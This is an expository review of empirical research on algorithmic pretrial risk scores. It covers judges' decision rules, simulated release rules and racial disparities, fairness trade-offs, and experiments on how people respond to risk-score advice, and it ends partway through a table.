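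Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, looked for such rules in 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Since a legal settlement in 2019, the county has released most people charged with misdemeanours without a hearing, so the magistrates decide the more serious cases. They can grant a personal bond, which requires no upfront payment, or a secured bond, which does. They granted personal bonds in 17.5% of cases.

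The researchers found all the simple decision trees that came close to the best possible match with each magistrate's decisions. In about 18% of cases, all of these trees failed to predict the magistrate's decision. The researchers read the files for 100 of these cases and found three explanations: mistakes in the data, charges in other counties, and details that the data omitted, such as how badly someone had hurt a family member. They then set aside all the cases that the trees had failed to predict and fitted a tree with at most five levels of questions to the rest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions.

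That figure overstates how predictable the magistrates were. If a rule matches 85% of the remaining cases but fails on the ones set aside, it matches only about 70% of all cases. Hearings may also matter most in the cases set aside, because some of them depended on facts that came out there. Still, the trees did more than predict the usual refusal. One magistrate's tree was right about 92% of the time and did well on both kinds of bond.

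Age was important in predicting every magistrate's decisions, and the number of previous warrants was among the top 15 factors for 19 of the 21 magistrates. Whether the defendant was Black was among the top 15 for 12 magistrates, though it usually ranked low. This could mean that some magistrates treated Black defendants differently, but race could also be a proxy for something missing from the data. The ranking doesn't show whether being Black helped or hurt a defendant.

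Harris County magistrates also followed different rules when deciding whether to release defendants without payment. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, a magistrate made the same decision in both 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from unrecorded differences between the cases. But for one pair of magistrates, the rules that best described their decisions implied opposite decisions for 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger, so a young defendant's chance of release without payment could depend heavily on which magistrate was on duty.

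## Simulated release rules and their effect on racial gaps

Researchers can use past cases to simulate a rule that replaces judges' decisions and releases everyone below a certain predicted risk. They can then estimate the racial gap the rule would produce. They can also estimate how many more or fewer people would miss court or be rearrested, but they have to guess what the people judges detained would have done if released.

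### Ranking New York defendants by risk

The best-known simulation comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). They used New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, in which judges released about 74% of defendants. They trained a model on some of the cases and tested it on about 200,000 others. The model used the current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. It was a sequence of decision trees, and each new tree in such a sequence is built mainly to correct the errors of the earlier ones, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain.

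The model predicted missed court dates, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. Kleinberg and colleagues call a missed court date a "crime" for short, so their headline results on crime refer to missed court dates.

Judges often disagreed with the model about who was risky. They released almost half of the defendants in the top 1% of predicted risk, and 56% of those released missed court.

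The researchers simulated a release rule by ranking all the defendants by predicted risk and releasing those with the lowest risk first, until they reached the judges' release rate. Some of the people released in the simulation had actually been jailed, so the researchers estimated their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar recorded facts. The rule could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

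Those estimates rely on imputation, which fails if judges detained people for good reasons that aren't in the data. The researchers therefore ran a separate test that avoids most of the imputation. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, a strict judge with similar cases releases 80, and the strict judge's ten extra detentions prevent two missed court dates. The model can instead pick ten people to detain from the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known. If five of those ten missed court, the model's choices would have prevented five missed dates instead of two.

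In the real data, the model could have reduced missed court dates as much as the stricter judges did, with 48% as many extra detentions. This is strong evidence that the model ranked defendants better than the judges did. The evidence is weaker for people whom even the most lenient judges detained, and the estimated gains shrank when the researchers made pessimistic assumptions about them.

The gains also depend on the model. In Dane County, replacing the judge's decisions with PSA recommendations would have made classification worse.

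### What the ranking does to the jail population

Kleinberg and colleagues then repeated the simulation with limits on the racial make-up of the jail population. They kept the same predictions but let the release cut-off differ by race. All the rules in the table detain the same total number of people.

| Who decides | Reduction in missed court dates | Black share of people jailed | Hispanic share of people jailed |
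|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | – | 57% | 32% |
| Model, one cut-off for everyone | 24.7% | 60% | 30% |
| Model, same racial make-up as under judges | 24.6% | 57% | 32% |
| Model, equal release rates for all groups | 23.0% | 49% | 33% |

With a single cut-off, the model would have made the jail population slightly more Black than the judges did. Keeping the jail population's racial make-up the same as under the judges barely lowered the reduction in missed court dates, and requiring equal release rates across races lowered it by less than two percentage points. The shares of people jailed are more certain than the reductions in missed court dates because they follow directly from the model's ranking, without guesses about missing outcomes.

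The small increase in expected missed court dates makes sense if many defendants are close to the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is a 40% risk. Releasing a Black defendant with a 41% risk instead of a white defendant with a 39% risk adds 0.02 expected missed court dates. To change the racial make-up further, the court must swap defendants whose risks differ more. Releasing someone with a 50% risk instead of someone with a 30% risk adds 0.20, ten times as much.

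A court could also use the better ranking to jail fewer people. If it jailed 41.9% fewer people and 60% of those jailed were Black, the number of Black defendants in jail would fall by about 39%, even though their share would rise slightly. Whether the rule reduces racial disparity then depends on whether one counts the Black defendants jailed or compares each group's share of the jailed population.

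Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's work on the same city supports the finding that a single cut-off can widen the gap. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the release gap was 7.9 percentage points for their algorithm and 4.2 points for the judges. The two estimates use different adjustments for courtroom and time, so the difference between them is approximate.

A more accurate rule can have a larger racial gap than the judges it replaces, because imprecise predictions can narrow a gap when base rates differ. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* shows that a court could avoid the wider gap and keep nearly all of the improvement, but only by using race to set the cut-offs, which would raise legal questions in the United States.

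### Replacing judges only where they err

A judge who ignores the model's ranking may be predicting badly, but may also have information the model lacks or care about something besides missed court dates. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a test that tries to rule out these other explanations and applies it to New York City judges.

Suppose a judge releases many defendants with one set of recorded facts, and 40% of them miss court. The same judge detains many defendants with another set of facts, of whom at most 25% would have missed court. The researcher can get that upper limit from the outcomes of similar defendants released by more lenient judges. The judge could have reduced missed court dates without jailing more people by releasing some of the second group instead of some of the first. If the two groups differ in nothing else the judge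 cares about, the judge's predictions must be wrong.

The researcher has to specify which traits may affect the judge's standard and which may affect only the judge's estimate of risk. For example, the researcher can allow a judge to be stricter with Black defendants than with white defendants, then look for inconsistent decisions within each group. A judge who fails this test has made systematic mistakes about risk, but a prejudiced judge who predicts accurately could pass.

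Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. This is a lower bound because the test detects only mistakes that no permitted preference or private information could explain. The estimate is no reason to assume that every judge does worse than a model.

The mistakes were concentrated among defendants with very low or very high predicted risk. Judges did not distinguish enough between these two groups. Rambachan simulated a rule that replaced judges' decisions only where they made such mistakes. Its results were at least as good as the judges' own, however one weighed missed court dates against detention. Replacing judges in every case gave mixed results that depended on that weighing.

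Replacing a judge with a model removes the judge's mistakes, but it also discards anything useful the judge learned at the hearing. Suppose two defendants both have a 35% predicted risk, and one has told the police he plans to leave the state. A judge can detain that defendant, while a model without that fact treats the two alike. For a defendant with a 3% or 70% predicted risk, such a fact would have to be unusually informative to change the best decision.

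Partial replacement would narrow the release gap if the rule mainly released low-risk Black defendants whom judges had detained, and widen it if the rule mainly detained high-risk Black defendants whom judges had released. The share of judges who make mistakes is therefore not enough to predict how the gap would change.

### The cost of equal error rates

Calibrated scores generally cannot have equal error rates when groups' base rates differ, so a court that wants equal error rates must give up the single risk threshold. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues estimated how much this would increase violent rearrests in their 2017 study of Broward County, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They simulated rules for detaining 30% of defendants while preventing as many violent rearrests as possible.

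With one risk threshold for all defendants, the rule detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who were not rearrested for a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. When the researchers required the rule to meet any one of three standards of equality, the best rule used a different threshold for each race.

| Requirement | Increase in violent crime | Share of detainees below the single threshold |
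|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The other drawback, shown in the last column, is that some people would be jailed while others with a higher risk went free. With equal false positive rates, about one in seven people in jail would have a risk below the threshold that the court would otherwise have used for everyone.

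The trade-off seems much larger in Broward County than in New York, partly because the studies use different baselines. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* compared each rule with the judges' decisions, while the Broward County study compared each rule with the best possible rule. Compared with the best possible rule, equal release rates increased missed court dates by about 2% in New York and violent crime by 9% in Broward County. The remaining difference could come from the outcomes measured, the models or how risk was distributed in each place. Neither figure necessarily applies to courts elsewhere.

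Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that such estimates measure the wrong outcome because they rely on arrest data, while courts want to prevent crimes. If police are quicker to arrest Black offenders, a rule that looks less accurate at predicting arrests may be no worse at preventing crime.

For example, suppose police arrest 80% of Black offenders but only 50% of white offenders. A Black defendant with a 40% risk of rearrest then has a 50% risk of reoffending, while a white defendant with a 30% risk of rearrest has a 60% risk of reoffending. Detaining the white defendant looks like a mistake based on rearrest risk, but it prevents more crime.

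Their own simulation first confirms that equalizing high-risk labels across racial groups worsens results when rearrest is the measure. They fitted models to Broward County data and adjusted one until Black defendants and others received high-risk labels at nearly the same rate. The table uses a follow-up dataset of rearrests to compare the adjusted model's errors with the standard model's. The article swaps its definitions of false positives and false negatives in this passage, so the table's rows describe the errors in words.

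| | Standard model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants labelled high risk who did not reoffend | 63 | 2 |
| Black defendants labelled low risk who did | 107 | 250 |
| Other defendants labelled high risk who did not reoffend | 27 | 1 |
| Other defendants labelled low risk who did | 124 | 171 |

The adjusted model avoided 87 false alarms but missed 190 more people who were rearrested, so it labeled 277 fewer people high-risk overall. Many of the additional misses could therefore result from greater leniency toward everyone, which is a separate choice from treating the groups equally. The Broward County estimates by Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoid this problem because every rule detains 30% of defendants.

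Cofone and Khern-am-nuai respond that the 190 extra errors do not necessarily harm society, because rearrest is a biased measure of reoffending. They also argue that anyone who thinks COMPAS is biased should not expect a fairness constraint to make its predictions of actual reoffending less accurate. This is too strong, because a constraint helps only if it corrects in the right direction and by about the right amount. In the example above, if police arrested 80% of offenders of both races, the real risks would be 50% and 37.5%, and detaining the white defendant would prevent less crime.

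The direction is uncertain for violent crime, the outcome in the 2017 estimates. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research that finds no higher rate of violent offending by Black people after controlling for factors such as neighbourhood crime and economic conditions. But the harm to public safety from releasing someone depends on that person's actual risk, including any part of it related to poverty or neighbourhood. In the police records that Fogliato and colleagues studied, Black violent offenders were less likely than white ones to be arrested. If that pattern also held for people on release, correcting the data could increase the estimated harm to public safety from equal detention rates.

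Their objection is stronger for drug arrests, where the evidence of unequal policing is better. It matters less for the New York simulation, which counts missed court dates instead of arrests, so that simulation is better evidence that release rules can greatly reduce disparity without making outcomes much worse.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also point to research on model multiplicity, the finding that many models can predict an outcome about equally well. A developer may therefore be able to find one with a smaller racial disparity and no loss of accuracy. This is a good reason to search for alternatives before accepting a trade-off, although it doesn't get around the impossibility result.

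Their article also claims that standard models amplify the bias in their data. In the Broward County data, Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to be labelled high risk. In the predictions of a model trained on those data, the ratio was 2.66. But "high risk" in the data meant a COMPAS score of 6 to 10, so the result shows that a model can exaggerate disparities in COMPAS labels, not that COMPAS exaggerated disparities in arrests. Part of the increase may come from forcing the model to give a yes-or-no answer. If 60% of people with a certain record have high scores, a model that picks the likelier label will label all of them high risk.

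### Removing racial differences from the inputs

*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* changes a rule in another way, by subtracting racial differences from a formula's inputs. To calculate how much to subtract, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull must compare people with the same potential for misconduct, including people who stayed in jail.

Their solution again uses the trend across lenient and strict judges, but separately for each input. Suppose a court has 1,000 Black defendants, of whom 400 have a prior felony conviction. Extending the trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate that 400 of the 1,000 would commit misconduct. The same calculation, counting only misconduct by people with a felony conviction, gives 220. The researcher knows everyone's criminal record, so can subtract these 220 from the 400 people with a felony conviction. That leaves 180 people with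 a conviction among the 600 who would not commit misconduct. The table compares these results with hypothetical figures for 1,000 white defendants.

| Share with a prior felony conviction | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct | 220 of 400 (55%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 5 points |
| Would not commit misconduct | 180 of 600 (30%) | 140 of 700 (20%) | 10 points |

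Across both races, 35% of defendants would commit misconduct, so the average difference is 0.35 × 5 + 0.65 × 10 = 8.25 points. If a felony conviction adds 4 percentage points to predicted risk, this input makes Black defendants' scores 0.33 points higher on average than those of white defendants with the same potential. The researcher removes the difference by subtracting 0.0825 from the felony input for every Black defendant, then adjusts the other inputs in the same way.

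In a formula that adds up its inputs, these subtractions together lower every Black defendant's score by the same amount. This has the same effect as giving Black defendants a slightly higher cut-off for detention. The method is therefore similar to using race-specific thresholds, but it adds a way to calculate the adjustment when many outcomes are missing.

The adjustment also equalises only an average. In the example, a difference of 1.75 points remains among people who would not commit misconduct and one of −3.25 points among people who would, and these cancel out when weighted. A court concerned only about people wrongly jailed would need a larger adjustment.

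The accuracy gain in New York City came from correcting for selective labels, so it does not show that removing racial differences from the inputs has no drawbacks.

### Why judges with the same scores could decide differently

All these simulations apply the rule without exception, but a real judge can ignore the score, follow it only in some cases or combine it with other information. Suppose a rule recommends release for 80 of 100 white defendants and 75 of 100 Black defendants, a gap of 5 percentage points. If a judge follows every recommendation to detain, but also detains 10% of the white defendants and 20% of the Black defendants recommended for release, the release rates fall to 72% and 60%. The gap grows to 12 points even though the scores haven't changed.

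Overrides could also narrow the gap, or improve decisions if the judge has useful information. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* cannot show what effect overrides would have, because the New York judges in its data never saw the model's predictions.

Removing race from a score can have a different effect when a person makes the final decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) uses a mathematical model and a laboratory experiment to show that leaving group membership out of a prediction may fail to reduce disparities in a biased person's decisions, and may increase them.

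For example, suppose a tool that ignores race gives two defendants, one of them Black, a 30% risk, and a judge wrongly believes that Black defendants are riskier than their scores suggest. The judge may raise the Black defendant's risk to 36% and detain only that person. If the tool had already taken race into account and still reported 30% for both, a judge who knew this would have less reason to raise the Black defendant's risk.

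## How advice changes risk predictions for Black and white defendants

Simulated release rules leave out the person who reads the score. To study how a score affects that person's predictions, researchers can show it to some participants and not to others, then compare the two groups' predictions for the same defendants. Green and Chen ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They use the title phrase to mean racial disparities that arise from how people respond to a tool's advice. Such a disparity would occur, for example, if people trusted a high score more when the defendant was Black, even though the score meant the same thing for everyone.

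### Predictions with and without a score

Green and Chen built a risk tool from the records of 47,141 felony defendants who were arrested in large US counties between 1990 and 2009 and released before trial. It predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and 29.8% of the defendants did one or both. The tool used age, type of offence, past missed court dates, and the numbers of prior arrests and convictions, but not race or gender. Its AUC was 0.67, similar to those of the PSA and COMPAS, and it was calibrated for Black and white defendants.

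In June 2018, 554 Mechanical Turk workers made 13,850 predictions about 500 of these defendants. Each worker read 25 short defendant profiles, which included race and gender, and estimated each defendant's chance of misconduct in steps of 10 percentage points. The researchers randomly assigned 304 workers to see the tool's score and 250 to work without it.

Participants earned $2 plus a bonus based on a reward of 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for misconduct and 0 for none. If a defendant committed no misconduct, a prediction of 0% earned the full reward, 50% earned three-quarters of it and 100% earned nothing. This formula gives people the highest reward on average when they report their honest estimate.

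Courts had released all 500 defendants, so the researchers knew every outcome and did not have to impute any. But the results may not apply to the kinds of defendants whom judges usually detain.

### Fewer false positives for both groups

Participants who saw the tool's score made better predictions than those who did not, but they would have done better by copying it. Only 24% of them earned a higher average reward than the tool. The false positive rates below use a threshold of 50%.

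| | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without advice | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with advice | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Green and Chen also found that advice closed 39.3% of the gap between people's false positive rate and the tool's for Black defendants, and 39.5% for white defendants. Even so, people's false positive rate with advice was 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants.

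Advice can narrow the gap between false positive rates for Black and white defendants without changing their ratio. Suppose that people's false positive rates without advice are 22% for Black defendants and 11% for white defendants, and the tool's are 12% and 6%. If advice moves people's rates 40% of the way to the tool's for each group, they fall to 18% and 9%. The gap shrinks from 11 percentage points to 9, but the rate for Black defendants is still twice as high.

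Some racial gap in predictions would be likely even if people copied the tool exactly. In the larger set of records that Green and Chen used to test the tool, its false positive rate was 7.0% for Black defendants and 4.6% for white defendants. A racial gap in the predictions of people who see a score is therefore not enough to show a disparate interaction. The researcher also has to show that people responded to the score differently depending on the defendant's race, or on something related to race.

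### The influence of higher and lower scores

Green and Chen measured the response to advice with a formula for the score's influence on predictions about each defendant:

I = (t − c)/(r − c)

Here c is the average prediction of people who did not see the score, t is the average prediction of people who did, and r is the score. An influence of 0 means the score did not change the average prediction, and 1 means the average prediction equalled the score. The average influence was 0.61, so participants gave the score somewhat more weight than their own judgement.

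The researchers then separated defendants whose score was lower than the average prediction without advice from those whose score was higher.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of a lower score | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Average decrease in predicted risk | 14 points | 14 points |
| Influence of a higher score | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Average increase in predicted risk | 7.5 points | 6.3 points |

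Scores lower than people's predictions without advice had the same effect for both groups, but higher scores had more influence on predictions about Black defendants. For example, suppose people without advice put a defendant's risk at 40% and the tool's score is 50%. The average prediction rises to 46.8% if the defendant is Black (an influence of 0.68) and to 45.4% if the defendant is white (an influence of 0.54).

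That small difference of 1.4 points could matter more near a cut-off. Suppose 100 people would each have answered 40%, and everyone who responds to the score moves to 50%. Then 68 people move if the influence is 0.68, compared with 54 if it is 0.54. If a court treated 50% as high risk, 14 more of the 100 people would put the Black defendant in that category than would put the white defendant there.

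This result concerns defendants whose scores were higher than people's unaided estimates, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are not quite right to describe it as a disparate impact on high-risk defendants. A defendant with a score of 30% would be included if people without advice had estimated 20%, while a defendant with a score of 60% would not be included if they had estimated 70%.

### How strong the evidence is

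The difference in upward influence is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but its 95% confidence interval is 0.02 to 0.25, so the true difference could be negligible or quite large. The difference in how many points people added (7.5 versus 6.3) is not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.076).

The two results differ in strength partly because the influence formula divides by the distance between the score and the unaided prediction. If people raise their prediction by 2 points, the influence is 0.4 when the score is 5 points above the unaided prediction and 0.1 when it is 20 points above. Defendants whose scores are close to the unaided prediction therefore have a large effect on the average, which is why Green and Chen excluded 112 defendants for whom the distance was less than 5 points. The racial difference in influence was significant only among defendants whose score was about 10 points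 above the unaided prediction.

Green and Chen also compared individual predictions instead of averages for each defendant. The increases were 7.7 points for Black defendants and 6.4 points for white defendants, with a much smaller p-value of 0.003. About 15 participants who received advice judged each defendant, and each participant judged 25 defendants. Predictions that share a defendant or a participant tend to be similar, so a test that treats them as independent overstates the certainty.

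The researchers recorded beforehand that they expected advice to raise predictions more for Black defendants, which strengthens the finding that it did. They also expected advice to lower predictions more for white defendants, but this did not happen on the influence measure. The larger upward influence for Black defendants remained after the researchers adjusted for criminal record, type of charge and the distance between the score and the unaided prediction. This is suggestive evidence that race itself affected how people used a higher score.

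### Departures from the score

Many participants who saw the score gave a different answer, much as a judge can override a recommendation.

| Prediction compared with the score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Same | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Lower | 29.2% | 37.2% |

On average, people's predictions were 2.4 points above the risk score for Black defendants and 0.2 points below it for white defendants, a difference far too large to be chance. But once Green and Chen adjusted for other traits, the defendant's race had no significant relationship with these departures from the score. People tended to go above the score for defendants who were younger, faced a violent charge, had more prior arrests and convictions, or had missed court before. Black defendants in the sample averaged 2.3 prior convictions, compared with 1.5 for white defendants, and 33%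 had missed court before, compared with 19%.

Green and Chen attribute the pattern to double-counting. Suppose the tool gives a defendant a 50% risk, and 15 of those points come from several prior convictions. A participant who sees the 50%, notices the convictions and answers 60% has counted the convictions twice. Now suppose participants add 10 points for every defendant with several prior convictions, and that 50% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants have them. Participants would add an average of 5 points for Black defendants and 3 for white defendants, even if they paid no attention to race.

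Departures from the score can also have a simpler cause. People may start with their own estimate and move only part of the way to the score. Rearranging the influence formula gives:

t − r = (1 − I)(c − r)

Suppose influence is 0.6 for both groups, and people's unaided estimates are 10 points above the score for Black defendants and 5 points above it for white defendants. With advice, their predictions will be 4 points and 2 points above the score, so the advice shrinks the racial gap from 5 points to 2. A researcher who looked only at how far the advised predictions were from the score would see the 2-point gap and might wrongly blame the way people used the advice.

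Participants probably did both. Of the 156 who explained how they used the scores, 79 started from the score and adjusted it, which makes double-counting easy. Another 58 made their own judgement first, then took the score into account. The other 19 copied the score or ignored it. The influence measure, which takes unaided predictions into account, provides better evidence for double-counting. When the score was higher than those predictions, it had more influence for defendants with more prior convictions.

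### Other ways of presenting the score

In a follow-up experiment, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested whether courts could reduce these problems by presenting scores differently. In March 2019, 1,156 new participants each made predictions about 40 of 300 defendants. One group worked without a score, and five groups saw it in different ways:

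- **Plain score:** participants saw the number next to the profile.
- **Default answer:** the form already had the score filled in, and participants could change it.
- **Prediction first:** participants made a prediction, then saw the score and predicted again.
- **Explanation:** participants also saw which facts had raised or lowered the score.
- **Feedback:** after each prediction, participants learned what the defendant had actually done.

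With the plain score, higher scores had an influence of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. In the earlier example, with an unaided prediction of 40% and a score of 50%, the average prediction would be 45% for Black defendants and 41.2% for white defendants. Higher scores had more influence for Black defendants in all five groups, and the difference was significant in three of them.

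The follow-up makes it less likely that the first result was due to chance, but it doesn't show that race was the cause. The Black and white defendants in this sample differed more from each other than those in the first. Black defendants had an average of 2.8 prior convictions and white defendants 1.3, and 40% of Black defendants committed misconduct, compared with 21% of white defendants. Green and Chen's comparison of influence in the follow-up did not adjust for these differences, so it may reflect people's reactions to long records as well as to race. The racial difference in influence with a plain score was 0.14 in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second, so neither figure reliably indicates how large the difference would be elsewhere.

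The table compares three of the groups. The last two columns show the result for Black defendants minus the result for white defendants, so zero means no racial difference.

| | Average reward | Difference in influence of higher scores | Difference in average departure from the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 0.774 | 0.38 | 2.3 points |
| Prediction first | 0.782 | 0.07 | 0.6 points |
| Feedback | 0.751 | 0.38 | 4.1 points |

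Asking people to make a prediction before seeing the score produced the most accurate answers and the smallest racial differences. Compared with showing the plain score, it cut the difference in influence by 81.5% and the difference in departures by 73.9%. The researchers measured influence from each person's own initial answer for those who predicted first, but from the average answer of the group without a score for everyone else, so the 81.5% figure does not compare like with like. The departures do not depend on that starting point, so they are better evidence that predicting first helped.

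Part of the benefit came from practice. Participants' initial predictions for each defendant were better than those of people who never saw a score, and these predictions improved over the 40 cases. Participants seem to have learned what a reasonable estimate looked like by seeing the tool's scores for earlier defendants.

Feedback had the opposite effect, although it had helped people who predicted without a score in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. Participants who got feedback were no more accurate than people without any advice, and they had the largest racial difference in departures. Each outcome was yes or no, and after seeing the first one, many participants began to answer 0% or 100%. The reward formula penalises such answers heavily. For defendants who each have a 30% risk, answering 30% earns an average reward of 0.79, while 0% earns 0.70.

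Explaining the score did not make participants' predictions more accurate than showing the score alone did, and participants still went above the score more for Black defendants than for white ones. The explanations showed which facts the score already reflected, so they should have discouraged participants from counting those facts twice.

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, found that people made better decisions with a tool that gave advice only when it was likely to help than with one that always gave it. Better decisions overall would not necessarily narrow the racial gap.

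### Knowing when the tool is wrong

Courts that use risk scores often rely on judges to notice bad ones. Participants in both of Green and Chen's 2019 experiments did this poorly. In the first, the more confident people were in their predictions, the worse they did. Their ratings of the tool's accuracy and fairness were not significantly related to how accurate or fair it had been for the defendants they saw. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, warn of an "empty cycle of oversight", in which a court adopts a tool to correct people's judgement and then asks the same people to correct the tool.

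Apart from race and gender, participants knew nothing about a defendant that the tool had not already used, so they had little chance of spotting its mistakes. A judge may learn something at the hearing that the tool lacks, so these results are limited evidence about judges.

### Why yes-or-no predictions change less

People seem to follow advice much less when they have to answer yes or no. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) recruited 103 laypeople, most of whom said they had served on a jury. Each predicted whether 50 Broward County defendants would reoffend within two years, then saw the prediction of a tool that was 68% accurate and answered again. They changed 390 of 5,150 predictions (7.6%), and their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%.

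An average influence of 0.61 is compatible with so few changed answers. If someone moves from 20% to 35% after seeing a score of 45%, the influence is 0.6, but the person may still answer no. Participants in the yes-or-no experiment also agreed with the tool 72% of the time before they saw its advice, which left few answers for the advice to change.

Of the 390 changes, 260 were from yes to no and 130 were from no to yes. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that advice has a stronger effect when the tool predicts that a defendant will not reoffend. Their own counts suggest another explanation:

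| | Disagreements before advice | Disagreements after advice | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool predicted no reoffending, participant predicted reoffending | 1,149 | 939 | 18% |
| Tool predicted reoffending, participant predicted none | 309 | 229 | 26% |

Participants had predicted reoffending far more often than the tool, so advice had many more chances to change an answer from yes to no than from no to yes. Where the two disagreed, advice that a defendant would reoffend changed at least as large a share of answers as advice that a defendant would not. In a court where people overestimate risk, accurate advice could therefore lead to more releases even if people don't prefer lenient advice.

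Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also tried to increase participants' attention to the tool. Participants were more likely to follow its advice when they were paid for agreeing with it, but not when they received feedback or were paid for correct answers, although the feedback and correct-answer groups had only 20 people each. The profiles did not mention race, and the researchers did not report results by race, so the experiment cannot show whether there was a disparate interaction.

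### A failed replication

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*, looked for disparate interactions but could not reproduce them. In their study, Mechanical Turk workers predicted whether people sentenced in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years, with and without a risk assessment tool.

Unlike Green and Chen's experiment, theirs concerned people who had already been convicted, and the outcome covered a much longer period than the wait for a trial. Their tool also used race, because versions without it overestimated white people's risk of rearrest relative to Black people's. People may have less reason to adjust a score that already takes race into account. The failed replication makes it hard to treat disparate interactions as a general feature of how people use risk scores, but given these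 differences, it does not prove that the original result was a fluke.

Fogliato and colleagues also tested for anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. People who made their own prediction before seeing the score ended up closer to it than people who saw it at the start, the opposite of what strong anchoring would produce. The two groups' predictions were about equally good, which casts some doubt on the gain in accuracy that Green and Chen found from asking for a prediction first.

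Two other findings affect how to interpret all these experiments. Participants often predicted that someone would be rearrested even when they put the chance well below 50%. Green and Chen calculated false positive rates by applying a 50% threshold to people's estimates, so asking for yes-or-no answers might have produced different rates. Participants in the Pennsylvania experiment spent a median of 10 seconds on each person. Answering that quickly could lead people to copy a score without thinking or to ignore it, which a judge with someone's liberty at stake might not do.

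### From laypeople to judges

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review does not describe any repeat of these experiments using judges as participants. Its evidence about how judges respond to scores comes from court records and a field trial.

Green and Chen give reasons why judges might respond to risk scores less than laypeople do, or in a more racially unequal way. People with more expertise are usually less willing to take advice, and in one survey fewer than 10% of judges believed that a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. A judge who pays little attention to scores has few chances to use them unequally. But participants only read that a defendant was Black or white, while a judge learns the defendant's name and may see the person in court, which could make race more noticeable.

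Participants were also asked only to predict misconduct, whereas a judge must decide how much risk justifies detention. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) tested whether advice changes that judgement too.

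## How advice changes the weight given to risk

Two judges can agree that a defendant has a 40% risk of misconduct and still disagree about whether to jail him, because one cares more about his liberty. Green and Chen therefore divide the decision into two stages. The judge first estimates the defendant's risk, which they call perceived risk, and then weighs it against other considerations, such as the defendant's liberty, his ability to prepare a defence and the hardship to his family.

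Green and Chen suspected that a risk score affects the second stage of a judge's decision as well as the first, because it draws attention to risk and so gives risk more weight. Supporters of risk tools usually assume that a score only improves the judge's estimate of risk, which the judge then weighs as before.

### How better predictions can widen a gap

Suppose that average perceived risk is 40% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, and that each extra percentage point of perceived risk adds 0.5 points to the chance of detention. This 10-point difference then produces a 5-point gap in detention. If a score leads judges to give risk more weight, so that each point adds 0.8 points, the gap grows to 8 points, even though perceived risk hasn't changed.

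The detention gap can grow even if the score makes predictions more accurate and more equal. If the score corrects an overestimate and lowers average perceived risk for Black defendants from 40% to 38%, the difference in perceived risk shrinks to 8 points. But if each of those points adds 0.8 points to the detention rate, the detention gap is 6.4 points, wider than the original 5.

### Estimating perceived risk without asking

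When people make different decisions after seeing a score, they may have changed their estimates of risk, the weight they give to risk, or both. Either or both could explain the results of an earlier experiment that Green and Chen describe, in which 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one when they saw a risk assessment.

To separate the two, a researcher needs to know how much risk each participant perceives. But asking participants about risk would make even those without a score think about it, which could hide the effect under study. Green and Chen therefore had some participants make predictions and others make decisions.

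In May 2020, 2,140 Mechanical Turk workers took part. Of these, 1,040 considered pretrial defendants and 1,100 considered applicants for government home improvement loans. In each setting, about a quarter of the participants estimated the risk posed by 40 people, and the rest made yes-or-no decisions about 30 people. In both groups, only some participants saw a tool's score. The pretrial tool was similar to the one in Green and Chen's 2019 experiments and gave a percentage without recommending a decision.

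For each of 300 defendants, the researchers averaged about 18 predictions made with the score and, separately, about 18 made without it. They used each average as a measure of how risky the defendant seemed to people making decisions under the same condition. Each average had a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

### Perceived risk and detention

The score improved predictions and lowered the detention rate for both racial groups.

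| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk, Black defendants | 41.7% | 40.7% |
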